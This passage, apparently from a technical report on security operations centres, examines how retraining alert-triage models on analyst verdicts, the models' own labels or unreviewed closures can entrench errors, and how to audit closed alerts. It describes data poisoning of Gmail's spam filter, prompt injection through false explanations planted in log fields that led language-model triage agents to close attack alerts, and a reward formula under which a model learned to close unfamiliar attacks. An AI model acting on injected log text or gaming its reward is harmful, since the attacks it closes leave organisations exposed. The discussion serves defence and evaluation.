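A wrong label can do harm long after the training run that first used it. The retrained model affects which alerts analysts see, what they read before judging them and sometimes which disposition is archived, so it also influences the next round of labels. Much of the research on this loop comes from medicine. *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2020) points out that when doctors change their decisions because of an imperfect model, they also change the data that later versions learn from. *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models* (2022), by the same group, warns that updates can amplify a model's errors unless its developers work to prevent it.

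### Training on the analyst's verdict

A model trained on the analyst's verdicts learns to dismiss any type of attack that the analyst always misses. Suppose that all 40 attacks the analyst misses in the running example arrive through a trusted remote-support program, and that the original model catches 36 of them and 144 of the other 160. The next table shows the effect of retraining if nothing else changes.

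| | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks the model catches | 180 | 144 |
| Attacks that the analyst or the model catches | 196 | 160 |
| Attacks that both call benign | 4 | 40 |
| Agreement between the two | 85.9% | 86.1% |

A manager who tracks agreement would see it rise slightly, even though the model now misses a fifth of the attacks it used to catch. In practice, agreement would probably rise further, because the model would also learn the analyst's other habits.

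The loss is also hard to reverse. Before retraining, the analyst and the model disagreed about 36 of the 40 attacks, so a reviewer could have found those 36 by checking disagreements. After retraining, the two agree on all 40, so that check would find none of them. An early sign of this problem is that alerts flagged only by the model disappear for one program or alert type but remain common elsewhere.

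Weighting labels by their estimated reliability doesn't prevent this if the SOC keeps using old error rates. Under the original rates, an alert that both the analyst and the model call benign has a 0.02% chance of being an attack. After this retraining, the true chance is 40 in 16,969, or 0.24%, ten times as high. The SOC has to re-estimate the error rates whenever it changes the model.

### Training on the model's own verdicts

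When a model labels its own training data, retraining mainly makes it more confident. If it gives an alert a 60% chance of being an attack, it labels the alert "malicious", and the training loss is then lowest when the predicted probability is 100%. An attack with a predicted probability of 40% is labelled "benign", so retraining pushes that probability towards zero. The 20 attacks that the model misses in the running example therefore become harder to recover with each round.

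Malware detection researchers retrain models on the models' own labels anyway, which they call pseudo-labels, because new malicious programs appear faster than people can label them. *ADAPT* (Alam, Piplai and Rastogi, 2025) illustrates how this can work with two groups of points that slowly rotate around each other. A classifier that never retrains soon puts most points in the wrong group. One that retrains on its own labels at every step can follow the rotation, because each step is small enough for most of its labels to be right.

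When the change between rounds is too large, many of the new labels are wrong, the retrained model makes more mistakes, and the next labels are worse still. Malware researchers call this self-poisoning. Alam and colleagues describe DroidEvolver, which used several simple models to label Android apps and update itself without human help. It looked successful until other researchers tested it with a more realistic ratio of harmless to malicious apps, and its performance collapsed. *MORPH* (2024) reports that updating lowered even an improved version's F1 score by 2.65%. *LFreeDA* (2025), another malware detector, avoids repeated self-training for this reason.

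A common precaution is to keep only the labels that the model gives with high confidence, but this can discard attacks more often than harmless alerts. Alam and colleagues found that malware changes more than harmless software, so models are less confident about it. Suppose 95% of the harmless alerts in the running example pass the confidence test but only half of the attacks do. The share of attacks in the training data would fall from 1% to about 0.5%, even if every remaining label were correct. ADAPT therefore sets separate thresholds for malware and harmless software. It also keeps the original human-labelled data in every round.

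Human labels help only if they remain a large enough part of the data. *Data Feedback Loops* (2022) analyses a system that starts with human labels, then adds fixed numbers of new human labels and the model's own labels in each round. Suppose a SOC starts with 20,000 human labels and adds 500 from analysts and 19,500 from the model every month. Human labels make up 51% of the data after one month and 11% after ten, and their share approaches 2.5% over time. In one of the paper's experiments, retraining made the classifier more accurate but more biased. A SOC that tracked only overall accuracy could easily miss a similar increase in bias.

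*MORPH* found that asking people to label selected cases reduced self-poisoning. This labeling takes analyst time in every round, even when the model appears to be doing well.

### Training only on disputed alerts

Disputed alerts are a distorted sample of a model's work, although they seem to be the ones it can learn most from. In the running example, the model flags 1,170 alerts, of which 180 (about 15%) are attacks. Only 36 of the 927 disputed alerts (about 4%) are attacks, because the disputed alerts exclude every attack that the analyst also flagged.

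| Model's verdict | Attacks among all alerts | Attacks among disputed alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 15.4% | 3.9% |
| Benign | 0.11% | 0.84% |

In the full queue, an alert that the model flags is about 145 times as likely to be an attack as one it clears, but in the disputed sample it is less than five times as likely. A model trained only on disputes would learn to put much less weight on evidence it had been using well, even if every label were correct. Its training data would also leave out the 144 attacks that the analyst and the model both recognised. In the next round, it may miss some of these obvious attacks. Those would then become disputes and enter the training data, while alerts it had just learned to judge correctly would drop out, so its performance could swing back and forth without improving.

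The four attacks and 99 harmless alerts that both the analyst and the model misjudge never enter the sample either. Further rounds will not correct these errors unless the analyst or the model changes a verdict for some other reason.

Statisticians can often correct a distorted sample by giving more weight to the kinds of case that are rare in it. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) explains that this requires almost every kind of case to have some chance of getting a label. Undisputed alerts have no chance under this policy, so there are no labels to weight. If the SOC also reviewed a random 1% of the 17,176 undisputed alerts, it could count each of those 172 labels 100 times. The weighted sample would be correct on average, but any single sample could be far off. There is only about a 4% chance that the 172 would include any of the four shared misses,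 and each one included would count as 100 attacks.

Adding all the undisputed alerts without review restores the proportions and takes no analyst time, but it also adds wrong labels for the 103 alerts that the analyst and the model both misjudged. If a SOC leaves disputed alerts out of the training data, its model learns nothing from them, and the same types of alert remain in dispute after every retraining.

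### Closing alerts without review

A SOC that closes alerts automatically gets labels mainly for the alerts it keeps open. *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017) named this problem and illustrated it with bail decisions. A court learns whether a defendant would have failed to appear only if a judge releases that defendant, so the cases with known outcomes are not a random sample. According to D’Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, selective labels are still the core problem in judging whether an AI system would improve on human decisions.

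In the running example, the model would close 18,830 alerts, including 20 attacks, and investigators would label only the other 1,170. Some SOCs then record each closure as "benign" and train on it, so the model learns from its own verdicts, including the 20 wrong ones. Leaving the closures out avoids those wrong labels but skews the training data, because attacks make up 15% of the labelled alerts and only 1% of the queue. Weights can correct this imbalance, but *Learning the Truth From Only One Side of the Story* (2020) stresses that the problem goes beyond imbalance. The model has no labelled examples of the attacks it closes, so weighting the other alerts can't teach it to recognise them.

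Over several rounds, this policy corrects the model when it wrongly treats alerts as dangerous, but not when it wrongly treats them as harmless. If the model wrongly rates a type of alert as dangerous, investigators examine those alerts and label them harmless. Suppose that 2% of another type are attacks, and investigators have labelled 50 alerts of that type. There is a 36% chance (0.98⁵⁰) that none of the 50 was an attack. The model would then learn that the whole type is harmless and start closing those alerts, so investigators would no longer label any that could correct the error. If 1,000 such alerts arrived every month, the SOC would close about 20 attacks a month and have no record of any mistake.

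*Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) proves that retraining on such data can produce a model as far from the right one as the range of possible models allows. The proof uses an artificial example with one adjustable number. Translated to a SOC, the example has two types of alert, A (10% of alerts) and B (90%), and both are always attacks. Raising the number makes the model more confident that type A is an attack and equally confident that type B is harmless.

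1. The model escalates type A and closes type B, so investigators see only type A.
2. They confirm that every alert they see is an attack.
3. Retraining on these labels raises the number as far as it will go, and the model dismisses type B with as much confidence as it can.

With labels for every alert, retraining would have moved the number to its lowest permitted value, where the model gives both types a 50% chance. The example does not depend on attackers changing their behaviour, and more labels of the same kind would not change the result. Real models have many adjustable numbers and can often treat two types separately, so the failure would usually be less extreme.

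Valdrighi and colleagues also propose a remedy for cases without labels. Instead of ignoring them, the developer specifies the lowest and highest plausible probability of a positive label for each and trains the model against a pessimistic estimate of its loss within that range. For a simple linear classifier, the resulting update differs from the one with full labels by at most a constant multiplied by

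average of (1 − *O*) × (*u* − *l*)

Here *O* is 1 if the SOC has a label and 0 if it doesn't, and *u* and *l* are the upper and lower limits. In the running example, 94% of alerts would have no label. If the SOC knew nothing about them, the limits would be 0 and 1 and the average would be 0.94. If it could show that no type of closed alert contained more than 2% attacks, the average would fall to 0.019. In a lending simulation, the method did nearly as well as training with complete labels. But a SOC would first need reliable limits, and to get them it has to look at some of the alerts it closes.

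De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, note that standard corrections for a biased sample often don't work here. They suggest a remedy that takes less work, filling in some missing labels with the experts' decision where experts consistently make the same one. This would suit the student tunnels at the university. But it would also label every attack through the trusted remote-support program as benign, because experts would consistently make the same mistake about these attacks.

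Labels can also mislead when the SOC does act. Suppose a model warns about a laptop, the SOC disconnects it, and the attacker gets nothing. If the label records whether any damage occurred, the case looks harmless, and the next model may give similar alerts a low score. *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (2020) describes how people act on a risk score to prevent the outcome it predicts, and the next model then learns from the altered outcomes. Colacci (2025), in *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment*, suggests that a hospital retraining a model already in use could reduce this problem by leaving out outcomes the model may have influenced. A SOC that did the same would lose many successful defences from its training data. It could keep them by recording the alert's cause in a separate field.

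### How many corrections reach the model

The table uses the Microsoft phishing trial to estimate how many corrections different policies would produce. For every 100 attacks that the agent wrongly calls benign, the trial's proportions imply 1,900 harmless emails that it correctly calls benign. The estimates assume analysts flag such emails at the rates Bono found.

| Treatment of benign verdicts | Attacks analysts label malicious | Harmless emails analysts label malicious | Attacks without a corrective label |
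|---|---|---|---|
| Analysts judge without seeing the verdict | 83 | 665 | 17 |
| Analysts see the verdict first | 54 | 266 | 46 |
| The agent closes the email | 0 | 0 | 100 |

Hiding the model's verdict from analysts gives the SOC 29 more corrective labels than showing it, and automatic closure gives it none. However, most of the analysts' objections are mistaken. Only 11% of the emails they flag without seeing the verdict are attacks, compared with 17% of those they flag after seeing it. The SOC therefore has to investigate the flagged emails before training on them, which takes about nine investigations per correct label when the verdict is hidden and six when it is shown.

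The missing corrections can keep a mistake in place. Suppose the agent can't tell 100 similar emails apart and calls them all benign, but 15 are attacks. A SOC that considers a missed attack ten times as bad as a false alarm should escalate the whole group, since 15% is above its threshold of 9.1%. If analysts judge the emails without seeing the agent's verdict, about 12 malicious labels will remain after investigators clear the harmless emails. The retrained agent will then estimate a 12% risk and start to escalate the group. If analysts see the verdict, only about eight malicious labels will remain, so the retrained agent will estimate 8% and call the group benign again. In the next round, analysts will see the same wrong verdict and probably produce the same labels.

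These estimates are extrapolated from errors that Bono planted in phishing emails, and an agent's natural mistakes would probably lead to fewer corrections. The trial also measured only one session, with no retraining. The zero for automatic closure is more certain, because analysts can't correct the verdict on an email they never open.

### Rewards that favour closing

When developers train a language model with reinforcement learning, the reward formula matters as much as the labels. Canale trained a small open model on 1,208 simulated alerts with correct labels, then trained it further with rewards. He left ten attack types out of the training to test how the model handled unfamiliar attacks. Before the reward training, the model wrongly closed 36% of the alerts for those types. Afterwards, it wrongly closed between 43% and 86% of them in six runs.

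The model could send an alert to review as well as judge it malicious or benign. Closing a harmless alert earned 1 point and closing an attack cost 1, while sending an attack to review earned half a point and sending a harmless alert to review earned nothing. If *p* is the chance of an attack, the expected rewards are

close: (1 − *p*) − *p* = 1 − 2*p*

review: 0.5*p*

Closing is rewarded more whenever *p* is below 40%. A SOC that considers a false closure ten times as bad as a false escalation would want to close alerts only when *p* is below 9.1%. Canale suggests that the model learned this incentive, and that its performance fell most on unfamiliar attacks because it gave them the lowest probabilities, but he couldn't test this explanation directly.

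He then made the penalty for closing an attack five times as large, which lowers the break-even point to about 15%. Wrongful closures of unfamiliar attacks fell from 57% to 43% in one run but rose from 68% to 70% in another. This is partly because the training method compares several answers to the same alert and rescales their rewards. If those answers include only closures and reviews, the rescaling cancels the larger penalty. Training on the labelled examples a second time, without rewards, reduced wrongful closures to 13%. A SOC therefore can't assume that setting rewards to reflect the harm of each error will produce a model that acts accordingly.

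### When correct labels become outdated

Researchers use "concept drift" for changes that make old training data a poor guide to new cases. Alam and colleagues distinguish three kinds. The alerts can change, for instance when a company installs new software. Attacks can become more or less common. The right label for the same alert can also change, as it does when a firewall starts blocking the attacker's address.

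In that last case, a model trained on all accumulated labels can stay out of date for years. Suppose analysts escalate 100 alerts a month about the address for six months, then close 100 a month once the firewall blocks it. The share of malicious labels *k* months after the block is 6/(6 + *k*), which takes six months to fall to 50%. If the model escalates anything above 9.1%, it will keep escalating these alerts for five years. A model trained only on the latest month's labels would stop after one month.

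But training only on recent labels can make the model worse at detecting rare attacks. If a type of attack appears once every two months on average, a given month has a 61% chance of containing no example of it. The SOC can reduce the conflict between keeping labels current and retaining rare examples by keeping two sets of labels. Labels that record the cause of a confirmed attack can accumulate, because the cause doesn't change, while labels that record whether an alert needed a response should come from recent months.

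Drift can do damage before the usual performance measures show it. Canale trained a malware classifier on three months of files and followed it for eleven more. It still ranked malicious files above harmless ones almost perfectly. But he had set its threshold to flag 0.1% of harmless files, and in two of the months it actually flagged 0.35% and 0.62%. With the 19,800 harmless alerts in the running example, false escalations would rise from 20 to as many as 123. Files from malware families absent from the training data also grew from 1.3% to 18% of a month's malware, and in some months the classifier caught as few as 70% of those files.

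Unfamiliar programs also caused the drop in REFINE's accuracy on NTLM-Hash alerts. Chen and colleagues calculate that correcting only the false escalations of those programs would have raised accuracy from 0.537 to 0.980. A SOC can watch for this by counting the alerts that involve programs new to the model. The other signal is a drop in accuracy, for example to more than two standard deviations below the recent average. Measuring that requires recent labels from people, and the model may have been wrong for weeks by the time those labels arrive.

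### Deliberate manipulation

Attackers sometimes try to corrupt the feedback itself, which is called data poisoning. *Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018) describes how groups of spammers reported huge numbers of their own emails to Gmail as "not spam", hoping the filter would learn to let such messages through. Bursztein counts at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018. Attackers also report legitimate content as harmful to damage a competitor or take revenge.

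Outsiders usually can't enter dispositions in a SOC's records, but they can influence them. Employees and customers report suspicious messages, and an attacker may control some of their accounts. An attacker can also make harmful activity resemble something that analysts routinely dismiss. If an analyst or a model closes the alert and the SOC trains on the closure, one successful deception also affects the model's verdicts on later alerts. REFINE has no protection against this, because Chen and colleagues assume that nobody has manipulated the labels.

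Attackers can also mislead language models by writing false explanations into log fields, as in Canale's tests. A system that stores past cases could later retrieve such an explanation as a precedent, even for an alert that contains no misleading text. It is unclear how often this would happen, because Canale trained his models on the simulation's true labels, not on their own closures.

His full pipeline was harder to deceive. For seven attacks, the automated attacker wrote explanations into every field it controlled. It got the model to close alerts for two of the attacks, but each attack had also raised another alert that the attacker couldn't influence. Keeping those other alerts open protects the SOC's immediate decision but not the training data. If a SOC trained on the pipeline's closures, the 109 attack-related alerts that the pipeline closed without missing an attack would still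 be wrongly labeled benign.

### Safeguards and what they cost

The first safeguard is to record each label's provenance (who or what assigned it, and on what evidence). The record should include the model version, whether the analyst had seen the model's verdict, whether an investigation later confirmed the label, and whether the decision relied on text that an outsider could have written. The SOC can then exclude doubtful labels or give them less weight, and if a source turns out to be unreliable, it can find every label from that source. This takes extra work, and strict exclusion can remove most of the data, as it did in the offline evaluation at Sophos.

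**Limits on one source's influence.** Bursztein recommends limiting how many examples each user can contribute, or giving each additional report from the same user less weight. This works well for an email service with millions of users, but a SOC has few analysts. In the university study, three people handled 100 of the 108 tickets, so a limit of ten labels per analyst would leave at most 38 of the 108. A SOC could instead limit labels from any one customer, reported address or explanation, and ask a second analyst to confirm unusual batches. A limit will sometimes suppress a correct minority view, such as that of the only analyst who understands a system.

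Waiting before training gives investigators time to correct labels. At the Illinois centre, scans that nobody had considered important preceded a break-in by about a month, and investigations took 53 days on average. A SOC that trained on dismissals after a week would have taught its model that those scans were harmless. With a longer delay, it could confirm an attack and relabel every connected alert before training. But a model that is two months behind responds slowly to new attacks, and Alam and colleagues warn that delayed labels leave users exposed to malware for longer. One compromise is to train on confirmed attacks quickly but wait longer before training on dismissals. This will increase false escalations for a while, since the model will take longer to learn about new harmless activity.

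A fixed test set can stop a bad update before it affects live alerts. Bursztein calls this a golden dataset, a collection of attacks and normal cases that every new version has to classify correctly. It should be separate from the training data, and its labels need independent confirmation. An overall score on the set isn't enough. *An Empirical Analysis of Backward Compatibility in Machine Learning Systems* points out that an update can improve a model on average and still introduce new errors that cause trouble for the people and systems that rely on it. A new version that catches 182 of the 200 attacks in the running example, up from 180, may have gained ten and lost eight that the old version caught.

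The set also has to be large. In one REFINE run, two revised sets of instructions got all five alerts in their training batch right, but their accuracy on the full 100 alerts was 0.22 and 0.21. Rare attacks need the most examples. If an update causes the model to miss 10% of one type of attack, five test cases of that type would still all pass 59% of the time (0.9⁵). With 29 cases, the chance falls below 5%. Collecting that many confirmed examples of every important type of attack may take years, and the SOC has to replace examples that drift has made irrelevant.

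Running the old and new models on the same live alerts can find problems that the test set doesn't cover. In the example of the trusted remote-support program, the old model would flag a cluster of alerts involving that program and the new one would close them. Someone then has to investigate the differences, since the comparison can't show which model is right.

If a harmful update gets through, the SOC needs to be able to restore an earlier version. It should save the model's weights, written instructions and stored cases together, because a restored model could repeat the same mistakes if it retrieved the same incorrect cases. Restoring an earlier version also discards whatever the newer one had learned correctly, perhaps including how to recognise a current attack. Unless the SOC removes the bad labels from its data, the next retraining will bring the problem back.

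| Policy | Main risk | Early sign | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train on the analyst's verdict | The model copies the attacks that the analyst always misses | Alerts flagged only by the model disappear for one program or alert type | Record the analyst's verdict first, and compare the old and new models on the same alerts |
| Train on the model's verdict | The model's errors confirm themselves | Confidence rises, but accuracy on alerts labelled by people doesn't | Add new human labels in every round |
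| Train only on disputed alerts | The sample distorts the evidence and omits shared mistakes | The new model fails on obvious alerts that the old one handled | Add undisputed alerts and review a random share of them |
| Leave disputed alerts out | The model never learns from its disagreements | The same types of alert are in dispute after every retraining | Adjudicate some disputes and train on the results |
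| Weight labels by reliability | The error rates behind the weights become outdated | Reviews find more attacks than the weights predict | Estimate the rates again after each change to the model |
| Close alerts without review | Missed attacks produce no corrective labels | Investigators see fewer and fewer types of alert | Send a random share of closures to analysts without showing the verdict |
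| Train with rewards | The reward makes closing too attractive | The model closes more alerts for attack types left out of training | Calculate the break-even probability and test on unfamiliar attacks |
| Accumulate all past labels | The model follows an outdated standard | False escalations cluster around new programs or blocked addresses | Use recent labels for responses and keep confirmed attacks |
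| Learn from outside reports or stored cases | Attackers get harmful activity labelled harmless | Many similar benign labels arrive from a few sources or cite the same explanation | Limit each source, delay training on closures, test every update and keep earlier versions |

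## Checking who was right after the alert is closed

A SOC needs to know which alerts really were attacks to estimate error rates or notice that an update has made its model worse. It can't learn this from the two verdicts when both may be wrong, so it needs evidence that turns up after the alert is closed or that it deliberately collects.

### Where later evidence comes from

The most reliable evidence comes from investigating a confirmed break-in. Investigators trace the attacker's steps and can relabel every alert that recorded one of those steps. But they start only once somebody has noticed the attack. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) covers the break-ins that Mandiant, Google's incident response business, investigated in 2025. Victims found the first evidence themselves in 52% of cases. An outside party told them in 34%, and the attackers told them in the other 14%, often to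 demand a ransom.

The median attack went unnoticed for 14 days, and the median espionage case for 122 days. These figures cover only attacks that somebody eventually discovered. Attackers who used BRICKSTORM, a program that gives them hidden access to a network, stayed for 393 days on average, but many organisations keep logs for only 90 days. By the time a victim looks for the alert it should have escalated, the records behind it may be gone.

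In threat hunting, analysts search the logs for attackers without waiting for an alert. Mandiant recommends ranking activity by how common it is and examining the outliers. A hunt can expose an attack that both the analyst and the model dismissed, but it finds little on equipment that sends no logs, such as many of the devices at a network's edge. Hunters also choose where to look, so you can't calculate an error rate for the whole queue from the number of attacks they find.

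Using new intelligence takes less work, since a SOC can keep the addresses and files from closed alerts and compare them with newer lists of known threats. Verdicts can change on VirusTotal, a service that scans files with dozens of antivirus engines. IMDEA Software (2023), a Spanish research institute, reports on a collection in which 600,000 files, or 0.3%, passed their first scan but were later called malicious by at least four engines. According to *Measuring Malware Detection Capability for Security Decision Making* (2024), detection improves mainly in the first 30 days, so a check after a month should catch much of the change. Researchers who need firmer labels wait longer. *Reviewer Integration and Performance Measurement for Malware Detection* (2015) uses rescans made eight months after file collection ended.

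A clean scan result, even after a long wait, doesn't prove that a file is harmless. *Maat* (2020) describes a malicious copy of an email app that a student built for a course. Every scanner on VirusTotal labeled it benign for three years. A new program that an attacker writes for one victim may go undetected in the same way.

Planted attacks avoid this uncertainty because the SOC knows the answer in advance. It can hire a red team, a group that imitates real attackers, or replay recordings of earlier attacks. To build ALERT-BENCH, Tsegai and colleagues replayed recorded logs through a working SIEM in their original order, let its rules raise alerts, and kept the answers where the agents couldn't reach them. In a live queue, someone outside the triage team has to know about the test and stop it before anyone disconnects a machine. The SOC must also remove the planted alerts from its training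 data and from its estimate of how common attacks are.

Planted attacks can be too easy to recognise. In ALERT-BENCH, two rules about web server errors produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and no harmless ones. A program that escalated every alert from those two rules and closed the rest would have caught 98% of the attack alerts with no false escalations, without examining any evidence. The agents in the study couldn't learn this shortcut because they had no access to the answers, but analysts who saw similar tests every month would. A SOC should therefore also plant harmless alerts from the same rules. Even then, the tests cover only the kinds of attack that somebody thought to plant.

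The remaining method is to have people review closed alerts without knowing the earlier verdicts. If the SOC picks the alerts at random, this is the only one of these methods that can estimate how many ordinary closures were wrong. Reviewers will still miss attacks that left no trace in the logs, and they also make mistakes.

### Designing the audit

An audit can run as follows:

1. Group all the alerts by the two original verdicts and by alert type. Include the alerts that both the analyst and the model called benign, since no disagreement will ever draw attention to those.
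2. Decide how many alerts to review in each group, and let software pick them at random after triage is finished. Nobody should know beforehand which alerts will be checked.
3. Copy the relevant logs immediately, before they expire.
4. Give the reviewer the alert and the evidence, but hide both verdicts, the disposition and the group the alert came from. Mix in some planted attacks to measure how many the reviewer catches.
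5. Investigate everything the reviewer flags, and check the files and addresses against new intelligence a month later.
6. Multiply each result by the number of alerts it represents.
7. Report the errors separately for each direction of disagreement and each alert type.

Suppose the SOC in the running example audits 1,200 of its 20,000 alerts, and the reviewers make no mistakes. It samples disputed alerts more heavily because attacks are more common among them. A typical result would be:

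| Verdicts | Alerts | Audited | Attacks found | Alerts each audit represents | Estimated attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both malicious | 243 | 100 | 59 | 2.43 | 143 |
| Model alone malicious | 927 | 300 | 12 | 3.09 | 37 |
| Analyst alone malicious | 1,897 | 300 | 3 | 6.32 | 19 |
| Both benign | 16,933 | 500 | 0 | 33.87 | 0 |
| Total | 20,000 | 1,200 | 74 | | 199 |

Without the weights, the SOC would conclude that 6.2% of its alerts are attacks (74 out of 1,200), but with them it gets the correct figure of 1.0%. The audit also suggests that the analyst dismissed about 37 attacks that the model had flagged, and that the model dismissed about 19 that the analyst had flagged. The estimate of 19 is rough because it is based on three attacks found among 300 alerts, and the whole group could plausibly contain anywhere from about 4 to 55.

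On these estimates, the model caught 90% of the attacks and the analyst 81%. But those percentages depend on the last group containing no attacks. The next calculation shows that it could still contain about 100, even though 500 audits found none. If it did, the model's catch rate would be only 60% and the analyst's 54%. The estimated false alarm rates, 5% and 10%, would hardly change.

At ten minutes each, 1,200 reviews would take 200 hours, and commercial SOCs vary widely in how much they check. *How to measure SOC quality* (Peters and Hencinski, 2021) describes daily checks at the security company Expel, which adapted an industrial standard for inspecting batches of goods. On a typical day, inspectors reviewed a random 20 of the roughly 500 alerts that analysts handled, and the day failed if they found more than four defects. That limit is lenient, because a sample of 20 would still pass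 63% of the time if a fifth of all alerts had a defect. The inspectors' check sheet also focuses on whether analysts followed the right process, and an analyst can follow it perfectly and still miss an attack.

Intezer, whose product closes alerts automatically, checks a larger share. Tevet (2025) reports in *Quality Assurance in Intezer's Autonomous SOC* that Intezer's analysts evaluate a random 5% of all alerts the system processes. For the company with 450,000 alerts a year in Intezer's example, this would mean 22,500 reviews a year. If the system had closed all 54 of that company's hidden threats, the sample would contain two or three of them on average, with a 6% chance of containing none.

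Expel's *How does SOC quality management balance speed and accuracy?* recommends having AI check all the work, rather than a sample, against written criteria. This is a good way to find missing documentation. However, a model that reads the same incomplete evidence that led to a wrong closure may accept that closure too, so the SOC would still need people to investigate a random sample.

Agreement figures are no substitute for an audit. Help Net Security's *Analysts got 19 minutes back every hour* (2026) gives Stellar Cyber's agreement figure of 99.7%. If that figure applies to the 8,047 alerts that the software closed, analysts disputed about 24 of them. A customer would learn more from what those 24 alerts turned out to be, and from an independent review of a random sample of the rest.

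### What a clean audit proves

Let *m* be the share of closed alerts that were attacks. If the SOC audits *n* closures at random, the chance of finding no attack is (1 − *m*)*ⁿ*. The 95% upper bound is the value of *m* at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *m*)*ⁿ* = 0.05, so *m* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. If *m* were above the bound, a clean audit would have had less than a one-in-twenty chance. The next table applies the bound to the 16,933 alerts that both the analyst and the model called benign.

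| Audits, no attack found | Upper bound on *m* | Possible missed attacks among 16,933 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | about 2,360 |
| 300 | 1.0% | about 169 |
| 500 | 0.6% | about 100 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | about 17 |

An error rate just below 1% could still mean 169 missed attacks, nearly as many as the 196 that the analyst or the model flagged. After 300 clean audits, the SOC therefore can't rule out that the analyst and the model together miss almost half of all attacks. After 3,000, it can rule out a miss rate much above 8%.

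The group in the running example contains four actual attacks. An audit of 300 alerts has about a 7% chance of including at least one of them, and an audit of 3,000 has about a 54% chance. For a 95% chance, the SOC would have to review roughly 8,900 alerts, more than half the group. Random audits are good at showing that there is no large problem, but finding a few individual attacks this way requires reviewing many alerts.

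Small daily samples can be pooled if nothing important changes. Twenty reviews a day come to 7,300 a year, and with no errors in a full year, the bound would fall to about 0.04%. But if the SOC had replaced its model in June, only the reviews since then would apply to the new one.

If the audit finds one missed attack, the bound rises to about 4.7/*n*, or to about 6.3/*n* if it finds two. One missed attack in 3,000 audited alerts would be compatible with up to 27 in the group.

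These figures assume that the reviewer recognises every attack. If the reviewer recognises only a share *s*, the bound for a clean audit rises to 3/(*sn*). In the exercise by Moosmann and colleagues, analysts identified attacks correctly in 19 of 24 decisions, or 79%. At that rate, the bound after a clean audit of 3,000 alerts would be 21 missed attacks instead of 17. Reviewers would probably recognise a smaller share of the attacks in this group, since two earlier verdicts on them were already wrong. If they recognised half, the bound would be 34. A reviewer who wrongly flags 10% of harmless alerts would also flag about 300 of the 3,000, and the SOC has to investigate those before it counts any as a missed attack.

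The bound applies to the whole group. If 500 clean audits are split equally across ten alert types, each type has only 50, and the upper bound for any one type is 5.8%. A SOC that wants to close one type automatically has to audit enough alerts of that type.

### How much a perfect recall score is worth

Recall, the share of threats that a system escalates, needs the same caution. If a system's true recall is *R*, it catches all of *k* independent threats with probability *Rᵏ*. Setting *Rᵏ* to 5% gives a one-sided 95% lower bound on recall of 0.05^(1/*k*) for a system that caught all *k*. The threat counts below come from tests of REFINE, the method that rewrites an agent's instructions using past dispositions. Chen and colleagues report that it caught every threat in each test set.

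| Alerts | Threats, all caught | Lower bound on recall |
|---|---|---|
| PROC2_HEYE, later test | 5 | 55% |
| NTLM-Hash, evolution set | 8 | 69% |
| NTLM-Hash, later test | 19 | 85% |
| Host-Process, evolution set | 40 | 93% |
| Phishing, evolution set | 50 | 94% |

Each result averages three runs of the method on the same threats, so catching the same five threats in all three runs counts as catching five, not 15.

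The bounds for the evolution sets are too optimistic, because REFINE used those alerts both to write the instructions and to choose among the versions. Suppose every version would catch 80% of future threats. Each would have a 17% chance of catching all eight in the set (0.8⁸). With ten unrelated versions, there would be an 84% chance that at least one got a perfect score, but that version would still catch only 80% of future threats. REFINE's versions are related, since each builds on an earlier one, but choosing the best score inflates it in the same way. REFINE also revises the instructions based on the threats they missed, so a perfect score may include a threat that one of the rules was written to catch.

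Catching all 40 threats in the Host-Process alerts would normally support a recall of at least 93%, but recall on the 60 later threats was 80.7%. Selection probably explains part of the drop, and changes in the alerts may explain the rest. To get a valid lower bound on recall, a SOC has to test the final version of the instructions on threats that weren't used to write or choose it. Once it uses the result to revise the instructions, it needs new threats for the next test.

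The accuracy figures don't apply directly to a live queue either. Chen and colleagues included as many of the available threats as they could, so threats were more common in their sets than in the SOC's normal stream.

### Widening and withdrawing authority

The SOC can use the earlier calculation to turn audit results into a rule for automatic closure. If a false closure is *C* times as bad as a false escalation, closing a type of alert does less harm on average than escalating it as long as fewer than 1 in *C* + 1 are attacks. The SOC should allow automatic closure only when the audit's upper bound on the share of attacks is below that limit. If the audits find no missed attacks, about 3*C* of them are enough.

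| A false closure is worse by | Highest acceptable share of attacks | Clean audits needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 9.1% | 32 |
| 50 times | 2.0% | 152 |
| 200 times | 0.5% | 601 |
| 1,000 times | 0.1% | 2,998 |

Reviewers did find attacks in the audit of 1,200 alerts. At a cost ratio of 50, the limit is 2.0%. Among the alerts that only the model flagged, 12 of the 300 audited were attacks. The 95% lower bound on that rate is 2.3%, which is above the limit, so the SOC should escalate these alerts even though the analyst called them benign. Among the alerts that only the analyst flagged, three of 300 were attacks. That rate, 1%, is below the limit, but its 95% upper bound is 2.6%, so the SOC should keep sending these alerts to a person and audit more of them before it lets the model close them.

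A SOC should fix the number of audits in advance. If it recalculates the bound every week and grants authority the first time the result looks good enough, an unsafe type of alert gets many chances to pass. Testing many types has a similar effect, since about one in 20 types that are exactly at the limit will pass by chance. The SOC can reduce the risk by starting with the types on which a mistake would do the least harm, and by continuing to audit a random share of the closures afterwards.

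Withdrawing authority should take less evidence than granting it, because a wrong withdrawal mostly creates extra work. When an audit finds a missed attack, the SOC can suspend automatic closure for that alert type and search for similar closures. It can restore the authority if the new upper bound is still below the limit. If audits show that analysts repeatedly dismiss attacks involving one trusted program, the SOC can also limit their authority by letting the model escalate those alerts without their agreement.

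The SOC should also use the new error rates to update its likelihood ratios and label weights. It needs separate rates for each model version and for each alert type with enough confirmed attacks to estimate them.

### When an audit should trigger retraining

REFINE has two triggers for rewriting its instructions. In what Chen and colleagues call the safety trigger, people check a sample of the alerts that the agent closed, and a single missed threat starts a new round immediately. The timeliness trigger starts a round when accuracy falls by a statistically significant amount, for example to more than two standard deviations below its recent average. Either trigger makes REFINE repeat the whole process with a new set of recent alerts.

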